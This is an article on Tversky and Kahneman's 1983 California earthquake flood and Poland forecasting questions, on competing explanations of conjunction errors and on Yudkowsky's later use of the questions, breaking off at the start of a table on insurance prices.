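# The California earthquake flood question and conjunction errors in forecasting

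## The flood question, the people who answered it and the results

The California earthquake flood question is a pair of forecasting questions that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982, they asked one group of students how likely it was that a massive flood would drown more than 1000 people somewhere in North America during 1983. They asked a second group about a narrower event, an earthquake in California sometime in 1983 that causes a flood in which more than 1000 people drown. The second group gave higher estimates.

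Those answers are inconsistent as probabilities, because a flood that follows a California earthquake is still a flood in North America. Writers on forecasting use the pair as a warning about detailed stories of the future, and some wrongly add that professional forecasters gave the answers. Forecasters did take part in the same research, but they answered questions about Poland and oil.

### The rule that the answers broke

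Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability that B happens, or P(A&B) ≤ P(B). Every way 1983 could have gone in which a California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America is also a way in which a flood drowns more than 1,000 people there. The flood caused by an earthquake therefore cannot be more probable than such a flood from any cause, however likely a person thinks each possibility is.

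The chance of a deadly flood equals the chance of one caused by a California earthquake plus the chance of one caused by anything else, such as a hurricane or a failed dam. The second chance may be tiny, but it cannot be negative, so a deadly flood from any cause is at least as likely as one caused by a California earthquake.

The conjunction rule holds however likely earthquakes are, and whether or not earthquakes and floods are independent. Tversky and Kahneman add that it also holds in several rivals to standard probability theory, so a respondent could not reject it by preferring one of those. The earthquake version of the question leaves out the phrase "in North America", so it could be read to include a Californian earthquake that drowned people on the far side of the Pacific, but few students are likely to have read it that way.

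### The students and the flood

The students were 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, where Kahneman taught. They rated the probability of several possible events of 1983 on a nine-point scale. The lowest category was "less than .01%", followed by 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, and 50% or more.

Half of the students saw the flood alone and the other half saw the flood with the earthquake. Psychologists call this a between-subjects test, in which different people judge the different versions and the researchers compare the groups. Because no student saw both versions, none could notice that one event contains the other or give two answers to the flood question that contradicted each other.

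Tversky and Kahneman summarized each group's answers with the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the answers together and taking the root that matches their number (the cube root for three answers). If three people answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 3.7%, which mostly reflects the one high answer, while their geometric mean is 1%. The geometric mean is a sensible choice on a scale that runs from 0.01% to 50%, because a few high answers would dominate an ordinary average.

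The geometric mean was 2.2% for the flood alone and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. The difference was significant at p < .01 by a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the answers from both groups together and checks whether one group's answers rank higher than chance would readily explain. A p-value below .01 means that, if the wording made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a hundred. The test uses only the order of the answers, so the number the researchers assigned to "50% or more" does not affect its result.

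The gap is modest in one way, because the means for the flood alone (2.2%) and for the earthquake and flood (3.1%) both fall between 2% and 5%, neighbouring categories with no option between them. If every student had chosen one of those two categories, the published means would correspond to roughly one in ten choosing 5% for the flood alone and a little under half choosing it for the earthquake and flood. The real answers must have been more spread out, so these proportions only illustrate the size of the shift.

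In another way, the gap understates the error, because the broader class should get a higher estimate, not just an equal one. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a different between-subjects test, about words in a novel. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group did the same for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, which include all the "ing" words as well as words like "present" and "content". Their median was 4.7. Multiplying the lower figure by about three would only make the two estimates equal. If half of the "n" words do not end in "ing", it would have to be multiplied by about six.

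The students put the chance of a flood caused by a California earthquake at 3.1%, but the chance of such a flood from any cause at only 2.2%. Multiplying the 2.2% by 1.4 would make the two estimates about equal, which is coherent only if California earthquakes are the sole possible cause. If they account for half of the risk, the estimate for any cause should have been 6.2%, nearly three times what the students gave.

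### The forecasters, Poland and oil

In July 1982 the two psychologists used the same design at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the 115 people who answered were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. Their work involved forecasting and planning, and many had used scenarios, which are descriptions of a sequence of events leading to some outcome.

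One group of forecasters judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The rest judged how likely it was that both this break and "a Russian invasion of Poland" would happen. Poland was then under martial law, so an invasion was not far-fetched. Both groups gave very low probabilities, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and the break together and only 0.14% for the break alone, again with p < .01 by a Mann-Whitney test.

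The oil question concerned "a 30% drop in the consumption of oil in the US in 1983". The longer version added "a dramatic increase in oil prices" before this. The geometric means were 0.36% with the price rise and 0.22% without it. Tversky and Kahneman describe this difference as statistically significant too, but give no p-value.

| Question | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
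|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood killing more than 1,000 (cause: California earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | about 1.4 |
| Break in US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | about 3.4 |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption (cause: price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | about 1.6 |

The oil effect was smaller than the Polish one, and Tversky and Kahneman offer an explanation that they label as speculation. A forecaster who tries to imagine Americans burning 30% less oil will probably think of a price shock unprompted, so mentioning one adds little. A break in diplomatic relations brings Poland to mind less readily. Tversky and Kahneman did not test this explanation on the oil question itself.

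The ratios are hard to compare directly because the steps on the answer scale were uneven. Moving up one category multiplies an answer by five between 0.1% and 0.5%, but by two and a half between 2% and 5%, so a similar change of mind produces a bigger ratio at the bottom of the scale, where the forecasters' answers lay. Measured in steps on a logarithmic scale, to match the geometric mean, the Poland gap is about three quarters of a category, the flood gap a bit under four tenths and the oil gap about three tenths. Poland still stands out, but the flood and oil effects are close to the same size. The table can't be used to rank forecasters against students, because the published account has no question that both groups answered.

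The article does not give the distribution of answers for any of the three questions, so readers cannot tell whether a few people's answers differed a lot between versions or many people's differed a little. The students were divided into halves, but the article does not give the exact size of each group, how the forecasters were split, or how people were assigned to a version. Calculating a geometric mean also requires specific numbers for "less than .01%" and "50% or more", and the article does not include the ones used. For the students' other questions, it includes only a remark that they showed the same pattern.

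Some of this comes from summarizing a large project. It tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, and Tversky and Kahneman call their article a "representative though not exhaustive summary" of it. They also concede that they built the problems to bring out conjunction errors, so the results are a poor guide to how often such errors happen elsewhere. There is little reason to suspect errors in the printed figures. Tversky and Kahneman's (1983) technical report, *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, came out four months before the journal article and gives the same samples, the same means and essentially the same wordings.

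### Where the mix-up comes from

Nothing in the 1983 article or the technical report suggests that forecasters answered the flood question. The three questions share a short section under the heading "Forecasts and Scenarios". Tversky and Kahneman begin it with the hypothesis that a possible cause and an outcome together could look more probable than the outcome alone, which they tested in two populations, "statistically naive students and professional forecasters". They first describe the flood question, which the students answered. A paragraph later they turn to the forecasters and note that the design and the response scales were the same as before, although the questions were different. A reader in a hurry, or one working from memory years afterwards, can easily remember the vivid flood question as one that the professional forecasters answered.

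In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman retells the flood question in a chapter mostly about the Linda problem, his and Amos Tversky's well-known question about a woman who might be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. He changes "1983" to "next year". He says that different groups judged the two versions and that the more detailed one got higher probabilities, but he gives no figures and does not say who the respondents were. The next sentence calls the effect "a trap for forecasters and their clients". That is a reasonable warning, and Kahneman never states that forecasters made the error on this question. But because he leaves out the students who answered it and mentions forecasters immediately afterward, readers could still think the respondents were forecasters.

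Some popular retellings wrongly say that the forecasters answered the flood question. The broad finding still holds, because professional forecasters showed the same pattern on two similarly constructed questions, but the flood percentages can't be quoted as expert judgment. Some accounts also give figures of 4% and 1% for the Poland question, whereas the geometric means in the 1983 article are 0.47% and 0.14%.

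### Fallacy and error

Tversky and Kahneman use two terms for violations of the conjunction rule. A conjunction fallacy, in their strict sense, occurs when someone compares the two events directly and judges "A and B" more probable than B. They use "conjunction error" for a violation that researchers infer by comparing the judgments of separate groups. The flood, Poland and oil results are all conjunction errors, because no participant in those studies compared the two versions.

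The article itself doesn't use the terms consistently. It also uses "conjunction errors" for a question about heart attacks in which people saw both statements side by side. Kahneman's 2011 definition of the fallacy still included direct comparison. Many later writers use "conjunction fallacy" for any violation of the conjunction rule, including the one in the flood question.

Tversky and Kahneman reserve the term "fallacy" for cases where most people who made the judgment would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real conceptual mistake and should have known better. They discussed the problem with some of the people who had ranked the events side by side, including a group of physicians who were dismayed at their own answers. They report no such conversation with the students who judged the flood or with the forecasters in Istanbul. A student who had put the earthquake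 flood at 5% could fairly reply that they had not been asked about any other flood.

If the two halves of the class were alike to begin with, there must have been students who would have given the earthquake flood a higher probability than a flood from any cause if asked each question alone. A between-subjects test cannot show how many there were. Tversky and Kahneman nonetheless argue that such tests may be closer to everyday reasoning than side-by-side comparisons are, because a physician or a political analyst usually considers one event and has little reason to look for a broader or narrower version of it. They add that even a sophisticated judge would find it very hard to make sure that no narrower version of an event would have seemed more probable than the event itself.

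## Why naming the earthquake raised the estimates, and whether that is a mistake

Nobody asked the students how they arrived at their numbers, so any explanation of the flood result has to rely on other experiments. Tversky and Kahneman based theirs on problems that paired a cause with its effect, and they altered some of these problems to see what made the errors appear or disappear.

### How a cause can raise an estimate

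A student who reads about an earthquake causing a flood has two things to estimate. One is the chance of a big enough earthquake in California in 1983. The other is the chance that more than 1,000 people would drown if it happened. The answer to the question is the product of the two:

P(earthquake and flood) = P(earthquake) × P(flood | earthquake)

The upright bar means "given". A student who puts both chances at 10% should answer 1%.

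Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional probability comes to mind too easily. When people see a cause next to its effect, they judge how readily one would produce the other, even when nobody asks them to. That conditional probability can't be lower than the joint probability, and for a rare cause it is much higher. It then acts as an anchor, pulling people's estimates towards it even if they don't intend to use it. A student who reads only about a flood has no such anchor. In the example, a student whose answer drifted halfway from 1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale would say 3.2%. Those figures are invented, but they show that a moderate pull is enough to raise an estimate considerably.

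Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a perspective drawing in which two objects are the same size on the paper. The one that seems farther away looks bigger, even on the paper, although viewers know the difference between an object's real size and its size in a picture.

A simpler explanation is that people may have misread "earthquake and flood" as "flood, if there is an earthquake". Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of misreading with a question about a health survey. They asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The students who wrongly gave the second group the higher figure put it at 45% on average. Other students, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. If the students who erred had all misread the question this way, the two averages should have been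 about the same. An anchor would explain why their average was lower, but it would also be lower if only some of them had misread the question.

The problem most similar to the flood question in the 1983 article is about a murder. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. When the list said that he "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. When it added "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Each student saw only one version. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause or motive tends to raise estimates when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people unprompted. The earthquake fits this description because people already expected a large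 one in California, but most would not think of it on hearing the word "flood".

### Why Linda is a different case

In the Linda problem, students read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version, 85% of 142 students judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. The detail about feminism raised the estimate because it fit this description, not because feminism causes people to work in banks. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. The flood question doesn't describe a person, so the higher estimates must come from the link between the earthquake and the flood.

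Later evidence suggests that these are partly separate errors. Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, gave 200 students thirteen conjunction problems and measured the size of each person's error on each. Errors on a health question correlated at 0.43 with errors on one of the tax questions, but errors on the Linda problem correlated at only about 0.1 with either. Much of the argument over Linda concerns what "bank teller" implies when it appears beside "feminist bank teller", and settling that may tell us little about forecasts that join a cause to an effect.

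### Cutting the link between age and heart attacks

Tversky and Kahneman tested the causal link more directly with a question about Mr. F., who was chosen at random from a survey of adult men. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. They then gave another 90 students a version in which the man over 55 was Mr. G., who was unrelated to Mr. F. Only 29% of these students chose the conjunction.

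Both facts were as likely as before but were no longer connected, so the connection seems to account for about half of the errors. The other half need another explanation, such as careless reading or a habit of averaging the two probabilities instead of multiplying them.

The errors also depend on the form of the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate percentages of the men in a survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked instead how many out of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made this error. Thinking of individual men makes it easier to see that the larger group includes the smaller one. Asking first what percentage were over 55 lowered the error rate to 31%, and combining the two changes lowered it to 11%.

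Counting may not help with the flood question. The survey students estimated both groups and could compare them, whereas each flood student judged only one event. Asking for the probability of the earthquake first looks more promising, because it would remind students that the earthquake might not happen. The 1983 article reports neither variation for floods.

### Which of the two estimates was wrong

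The conjunction rule does not show which of the two flood estimates to change. If earthquakes caused half of all such floods, either the estimate for floods in general should have been 6.2% instead of 2.2%, or the estimate for earthquake floods should have been 1.1% instead of 3.1%. If earthquakes caused only a tenth, the corrections would have to be larger, to 31% for floods in general or 0.22% for earthquake floods.

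Past floods give some reason to think that 2.2% was too low. In the century before 1983, at least three floods in the United States killed more than 2,000 people each: at Johnstown in 1889, when a dam failed, and in the hurricanes that struck Galveston in 1900 and Lake Okeechobee in 1928. Those three alone amount to about 3% a year. Hurricane Fifi, which killed thousands in Honduras in 1974, also counts if North America includes Central America. *The coming megafloods* (Dettinger and Ingram, 2013) describes geological evidence that rainfall alone has produced massive floods in California about every 200 years, most recently in 1861. If each such flood would kill more than 1,000 people, that is 0.5% a year from a single cause in a single state. On the other hand, by 1982 the United States had gone more than fifty years without a flood that deadly, and warnings and evacuations had improved.

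The earthquake estimate also reflects a real danger. In 1971 the San Fernando earthquake badly damaged the Lower Van Norman Dam above Los Angeles, and the authorities evacuated about 80,000 people while they lowered the reservoir. The dam held. But 3.1% a year means one such disaster roughly every 32 years, and California had never had one. Most of the state's large dams date from the twentieth century, and even at 3.1% a year, the chance of seeing no such disaster in fifty years is about one in five. So 3.1% looks too high, though the record is too short to rule it out, while 2.2% could easily be too low. Both groups may have been wrong, which is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people overestimate outcomes that come easily to mind, underestimate those that do not, or do both.

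### Floods that nobody thought of

Loosemore (2006), in a mailing-list post titled *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, offered a less damning explanation. The students asked only about a flood probably never thought of earthquakes. They considered ordinary floods, remembered few that had killed so many people, and gave a low estimate. The students whose question mentioned an earthquake more or less assumed it would cause the flood, and estimated the chance of a very deadly earthquake. Loosemore presented this as a possibility that still needed testing.

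The first half is close to what Tversky and Kahneman believed. They describe the longer version as a reminder that the expected earthquake could cause a flood, which implies that people who saw the shorter version had not considered this. The disagreement is over whether forgetting a cause excuses a low estimate. The question was about a massive flood from any cause, and someone who used the answer to plan for floods would be underprepared. The estimate is therefore mistaken, even if the mistake is understandable and involves no bad logic.

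The second half differs from the anchoring account. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people are misled by the chance of a flood given an earthquake, while according to Loosemore they are misled by the chance of the earthquake itself. Either would raise the estimate. The published flood data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because no group estimated the chance of the earthquake alone.

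Loosemore's argument also bears on an older defence of people's answers to the Linda problem. When "bank teller" appears beside "feminist bank teller", a reader may take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and on that reading choosing the feminist breaks no rule of probability. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes one reply, which is that the effect survives when each person sees only one of the two statements. The same reply works for the flood question. Students whose question did not mention the earthquake had no reason to read "a massive flood" as "a massive flood without an earthquake", and Loosemore accepts that they could not have inferred this.

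But he brings back a version of the idea. The students might have left out earthquake floods because none came to mind, so their answers covered only other kinds. Asking them would help to show whether this was a misreading or an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians who had made conjunction errors about patients' symptoms, and 60 of 62 said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. No such check exists for the flood question. Few students would probably insist that an earthquake flood isn't a flood, and any who said they would count one but hadn't thought of it would be admitting an oversight.

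Support theory is a general account of judgment based on this kind of oversight. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different estimates. Their main prediction is that "unpacking" a description, by spelling out some of the ways it could come true, raises its judged probability. "A flood caused by an earthquake or by anything else" should therefore get a higher estimate than "a flood".

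Support theory does allow the flood result. If people don't unpack "a flood" into its possible causes, whatever makes an earthquake flood seem likely adds nothing to their estimate for floods, so they can rate an earthquake flood as more likely than a flood. The theory's main prediction, however, is about fuller descriptions of the same event, and an earthquake flood is a narrower event. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also compared packed and unpacked descriptions and did not find the effect that the theory predicts. They were testing the idea that people read a category as its typical members, which would suit Loosemore's explanation just as well, because a typical flood comes from rain.

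### What the question may have told the students

The conjunction rule applies to two probabilities judged from the same information. A student who was asked about a California earthquake flood might assume that the researchers had a reason to ask, perhaps a geologist's warning. That student would then have evidence that a student asked only about floods lacked. Both students could be consistent, since the first would also have given a higher figure for floods in general if asked.

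This objection is fair, and comparing separate groups cannot rule it out. But the hint would need to have a large effect. If earthquakes caused half of all such floods, it would have to raise the earthquake estimate from 1.1% to 3.1%, and it was only one item in a questionnaire about several possible events.

*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea much further. It argues that people in everyday life expect to learn from what happens, so they judge how unsurprising an outcome would be, and that the conjunction rule does not apply to such judgments. When one experiment presented Linda as a record that happened to come up in a search of a social media database, the share of students choosing the conjunction fell from 64% to 39%. In another experiment, students bet on two rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They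 could bet that the second roll would be red, which wins one time in three, or that the first would be green and the second red, which wins two times in nine. At the start 61% chose the worse bet, and after 30 rounds 29% did.

Maguire and colleagues take the decline to mean that the students had stopped expecting to learn anything new about the die. But people gradually noticing a mistake would produce the same curve, and the researchers concede that their results may fit other explanations. Surprise is also different from what the flood students had to estimate, which was a probability in percent. Tversky and Kahneman had already pointed out that a tennis champion losing the first set is more surprising than the champion losing it and going on to win the match, but that it would be absurd to bet on the second outcome for that reason.

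### Would the same person make the error?

Another objection is that no individual student gave contradictory answers. Experiments that asked the same people both questions give some idea of how many would have, but the results are mixed.

Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed 60 people short animations of a ball falling towards a hole while a cannonball flew across its path. On average, people put the chance that the ball would land on the grass at 37.4%, but the chance that the cannonball would hit the ball and the ball would then land on the grass at 44.7%. Each person judged both, several scenes apart, and few noticed the repetition. The gap appeared again in a second experiment with 180 people, some of whom saw wording that stressed that both things had to happen, so misreading is an unlikely cause. But in Ludwin-Peery's comparison of thirteen problems, errors about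 the balls had almost no correlation with errors on the health and tax questions, so the ball experiments are uncertain evidence about forecasts.

People seem to make fewer conjunction errors when they forecast ordinary events. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (2018), asked 19 students in Dublin about pairs such as a rise in cigarette tax and a fall in smoking. The students judged each event alone and in combination, in random order. The average for the cause and effect together exceeded the average for the effect alone in only one of the five pairs, and the share of students making the error ranged from 5% to 37%. In a separate task, 85 people ranked such statements side by side, and only 13% of their rankings put the cause and effect together above the effect alone. These samples are small, and many of the causes were so obvious that mentioning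 them would add little. Even so, the results suggest that many of the students asked about the flood would have given consistent answers if they had seen both questions.

### Could random error produce the pattern?

Costello and colleagues doubt that conjunction errors need a special explanation at all. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a sample of cases and counting those in which the event happens. The counting is sound except that they misclassify each case with some small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is then

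(1 − 2d)P + d

Random error of this kind pushes estimates towards 50%, so people overestimate the probability of rare events. It also makes individual answers vary, so some people will rate "A and B" as more likely than B by chance.

That is not enough to explain the flood result, because equal error in both groups would leave their averages in the right order. The model needs conjunctions to attract additional error, which Costello and colleagues write as Δd, on the grounds that two events offer more chances for a slip than one. The average for "A and B" then exceeds the average for B when

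Δd × [1 − 2P(A&B)] > (1 − 2d) × [P(B) − P(A&B)]

For rare events the right-hand side is tiny. If the true chances were 1% for any flood and 0.5% for an earthquake flood, an additional error of about half a percentage point would reverse the averages, even if nobody was thinking about causes.

The heart-attack experiment does not rule out this model. Most men who have had heart attacks are fairly old, so "heart attack and over 55" is nearly as common as "heart attack". When the age describes an unrelated man instead, the conjunction is much rarer. The gap between the true probabilities is then wider, and random slips reverse their order less often, so the model also predicts fewer errors about Mr. G.

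The random-error explanation does less well at accounting for how low the forecasts were. Costello and colleagues best matched earlier conjunction data with error rates of around 0.1, and at that rate the average estimate even for an impossible event would be 10%. The students' geometric mean for floods was 2.2%, and the forecasters' geometric mean for a break in US–Soviet relations was 0.14%. Geometric means are lower than ordinary averages, so the comparison is rough. Even so, either the error rate was much lower for these questions or the answers were very widely scattered.

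Tversky and Kahneman had rejected the general idea in 1983, quoting the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out" and saying that they did not share it. Simulations support the later model. Costello and colleagues simulated participants with consistent beliefs and noisy counting, and their rates of conjunction error came within about seven percentage points, on average, of those of real people. Random error probably contributes something to the flood result. But it cannot easily explain the murder problem, in which adding a motive doubled the share of students who ranked the killing above drug addiction, unless the few extra words also added much more noise.

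### Replications

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the flood question or the Poland question, although researchers have rerun many classic experiments since 2020. They have paid more attention to the Linda problem. Cheng, Fong and colleagues, for instance, repeated a later Linda experiment with 1,032 participants and again found the conjunction effect.

The nearest substitutes are the causal questions in Ludwin-Peery's study, which asked the same people for both probabilities. The health question from 1983 produced reliable errors in all three of its samples. A tax question from a 2002 experiment produced them in one sample of 100 people but not in the next two, although two new questions modelled on it did. In a 1983 problem about Peter, a student runner, 76% of students ranked a fast second half-mile together with a sub-four-minute mile above one of the two alone,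 but the participants in 2020 rated the single event as more likely. A plausible cause therefore has an effect on only some questions, and the only direct evidence for the flood question is still the answers of 245 students in April 1982.

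## How Yudkowsky used the flood and Poland questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used both questions to warn people about detailed predictions. He started with the flood question and soon replaced it with the Poland question. He used only the Poland question in his 2007 blog posts and 2008 book chapter.

### From the flood to Poland

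In spring 2006 Yudkowsky was writing a chapter on biases in judging global risks for a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, were arguing over whether anyone could criticize the forecasts of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky posted his draft section on the conjunction fallacy to the list, and Loosemore quoted it at length in a reply on 3 May. The draft included both versions of the flood question and correctly identified the respondents as students, but it left out the percentages.

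Loosemore suggested that the students asked only about a flood had never thought of earthquakes, and also objected to using such results against futurists. Someone who lists five trends may be offering five overlapping reasons to expect one outcome, without claiming that all five will happen. The distinction is fair, because separate reasons to expect a flood make it more likely, and a forecast becomes less likely with each added trend only if it requires all of them.

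Yudkowsky answered that experiments had repeatedly disproved Loosemore's reading of the Linda problem. They were still arguing in August, by which time Loosemore had tried a betting problem from the 1983 article and picked the wrong answer in a hurry. In *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 25 August that Loosemore had made exactly the mistake the psychologists described, for exactly the reason they gave. He told Loosemore to read the literature and did not discuss the flood question.

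Six days later, in a draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* dated 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) replaced the flood question with the Poland question. He introduces it with the remark that the conjunction fallacy "similarly applies to futurological forecasts", and correctly identifies the respondents as professional analysts at a forecasting congress. He doesn't explain the change there or in *Two draft papers* (2006), an email of 4 June in which he circulated his drafts and asked readers to report gross mistakes. The Poland question suits the remark better because many of its respondents made forecasts for a living.

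The published version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), keeps the Poland question with trivial changes of wording. Its section on the conjunction fallacy does not include the flood question, so citing that section for the flood question is a mistake. The chapter also leaves out the Poland percentages, so its readers cannot tell how low both estimates were.

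### The case against misreading

In September 2007 Yudkowsky discussed the same material in three blog posts. The first, *Conjunction Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2007), describes three experiments. One concerns Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and was good at mathematics in school. Of 94 undergraduates, 92% thought he was most likely to be an accountant, less likely to be an accountant who plays jazz, and even less likely to play jazz. Training in probability and statistics did not help much. Of 32 graduate students at Stanford's business school who had taken advanced courses in these subjects, 83% also thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz.

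The second experiment is the bet that Loosemore got wrong. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students each chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. GRGRRR was chosen by 65% of them, although RGRRR was also on offer and appears whenever GRGRRR does. RGRRR appears in 20 rolls about one time in eight, and GRGRRR about one time in twelve, so the mistake cost a student roughly a dollar on average. Yudkowsky uses the bet to answer people who think that the students misunderstood the word "probable", since the students only had to want the $25.

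Yudkowsky discusses the Poland question third. Each forecaster saw only one statement, so he uses the question to argue against the "only B" reading, in which people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. He concludes that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. He closes by asking whether readers have a favourite futurist, and how many details that person adds to their predictions.

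Readers raised the "only B" excuse anyway, and the second post, *Conjunction Controversy or How They Nail It Down* (Yudkowsky, 2007), is a long answer to it. It repeats the Poland question and again does not mention the flood. Yudkowsky first points out that the excuse fails even on its own terms, because most bank tellers, including those who once joined protests, are probably not active feminists. "Bank teller and not a feminist" should therefore still rank above "feminist bank teller". He then turns to experiments in which Tversky and Kahneman checked what people had understood:

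- They gave 86 people a list of five statements about Linda that included either the bank teller or the feminist bank teller, but not both. The feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable.
- They asked 103 physicians about patients' symptoms, and reminded them that a patient could have more than one. When a rare symptom appeared both alone and with a typical one, an average of 91% ranked the pair as more likely.
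- They asked 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg, who came out as more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Participants also marked which strings of won and lost sets fitted each description, and they marked them correctly.

Betting reduced the error, but when 60 students chose which statement about Linda to put $10 on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence compares two groups. One ranked the statements by probability and the other by how much they resembled Linda, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. When readers still wanted to excuse the participants, he replied in the comments, "They still lose the bet. The patient still dies," meaning that understanding a mistake does not undo it.

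Yudkowsky concludes that researchers have almost completely settled the standard interpretation. For the Linda question, that is a reasonable view of the evidence he had in 2007, though he concedes that even a correlation of 0.99 does not prove that people judge probability by resemblance. The correlation also compares group averages, so it cannot show how any one person reasoned. The Poland question is a weaker case because it involves a cause and its effect rather than resemblance. Of the checks in the post, only the use of separate groups applies directly to the forecasters.

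### Making each detail pay

The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of the question, so they could not compare it with the other. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks what they could have done to avoid the conjunction error.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the word "and" should have alarmed the forecasters who rated the two events together. They should have noticed that they were being asked to endorse two separate events, and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. That would have brought their 0.47% down to about 0.12%, just below the 0.14% for the break alone. He also suggests that forecasters who saw only the break in relations should have thought of reasons why it might happen, since the question covers a break for any reason.

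He also suggests measuring the "absurdity" of each detail in bits, where each bit halves the probability. His example is a prediction about President Reagan. If a cut in funding for local governments has an even chance, its absurdity is one bit. If federal support for unwed mothers has a one in 16 chance, its absurdity is four bits. Together they add up to five bits, or a one in 32 chance. In the original experiment, 68% of people rated the two together as more likely than the support for unwed mothers, as if the plausible half made up for the implausible one.

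Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the chance of both only if the events are independent, or if the second probability is estimated on the assumption that the first event happens. This matters most when one event causes the other. If an earthquake has a 10% chance of happening, and would then have a 10% chance of causing a deadly flood, the chance of both is 1%. A forecaster who estimated the chance of a deadly flood from any cause at 2%, and multiplied that by the 10% chance of an earthquake, would get 0.2%, a fifth of the correct figure.

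Yudkowsky's broader advice holds up better. He tells readers to ask how anyone knows each detail of a story. He recalls a conversation with someone who was captivated by the theory that universes reproduce through black holes made by advanced civilizations. Evidence that universes reproduce would support only that part of the theory. The claims about black holes and civilizations need their own evidence, and until they have it, each should lower a reader's confidence in the whole theory. Yudkowsky applies the same test to a forecast of a nanotechnological arms race that begins when China breaks a treaty, asking why the country has to be China.

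### Which estimate to correct

One reader of *Conjunction Fallacy* complained that knowing about the error had left them "still pretty helpless", because they could not tell which of the two estimates was wrong, or by how much. A commenter who signed as "g" made a similar point on *Burdensome Details*.

Yudkowsky's two suggestions partly address this, because one lowers the estimate for the detailed version and the other raises the estimate for the plain one. If each forecaster had followed the suggestion that fitted their question, the gap would probably have shrunk, but both numbers could still have been wrong. If 0.47% was a fair estimate for an invasion followed by a break, cutting it to 0.12% would have made it less accurate, and the real error would have been the 0.14% estimate for a break alone. The factor of four comes from this one experiment, so it does not show how much to cut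 other estimates.

Watching for the word "and" would not have been enough on the flood question, because the longer version describes an earthquake "causing a flood" and does not contain the word. A student would have had to notice that "causing" also joins two events. Dividing the 3.1% by four would give a more sensible figure of about 0.8%, but it would not help the students who saw only the flood, who needed the other suggestion.

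Nick Tarleton, another commenter, thought that the mention of Poland might have given forecasters useful information. In that case, he wrote, their mistake would have been a failure of imagination rather than something as simple as the conjunction fallacy. A later commenter, Hastings, illustrated Tarleton's point with a number more than 150 digits long. It is very hard to tell whether such a number has a factor beginning with 2, but once somebody names a possible factor, a computer can check it in seconds. Richard Kennaway replied that until someone does the check, the claim that such a factor exists is still at least as probable as the claim that the named number is one.

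Kennaway and Hastings can both be right, because Kennaway's rule applies to one person's judgments, while Hastings describes two people with different clues. But a professional forecaster in July 1982 had probably already heard about the crisis in Poland, so mentioning it gave them little new information.

A commenter named Richard defended detailed scenarios by arguing that most futurists mean that something like their story will happen, and that a specific story helps people who struggle with abstractions. He admitted that audiences may then mistake the invented details for the actual claim. Yudkowsky's question about the favourite futurist is fair only once it is clear which details the futurist is actually predicting.

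### From the experiments to global risks

Yudkowsky goes further in the 2008 chapter than in the posts, drawing conclusions about how societies spend money on safety. His closest evidence is *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993), a study of travel insurance. He reports that three groups of business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance.

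| What the insurance covered | Average price students would pay |
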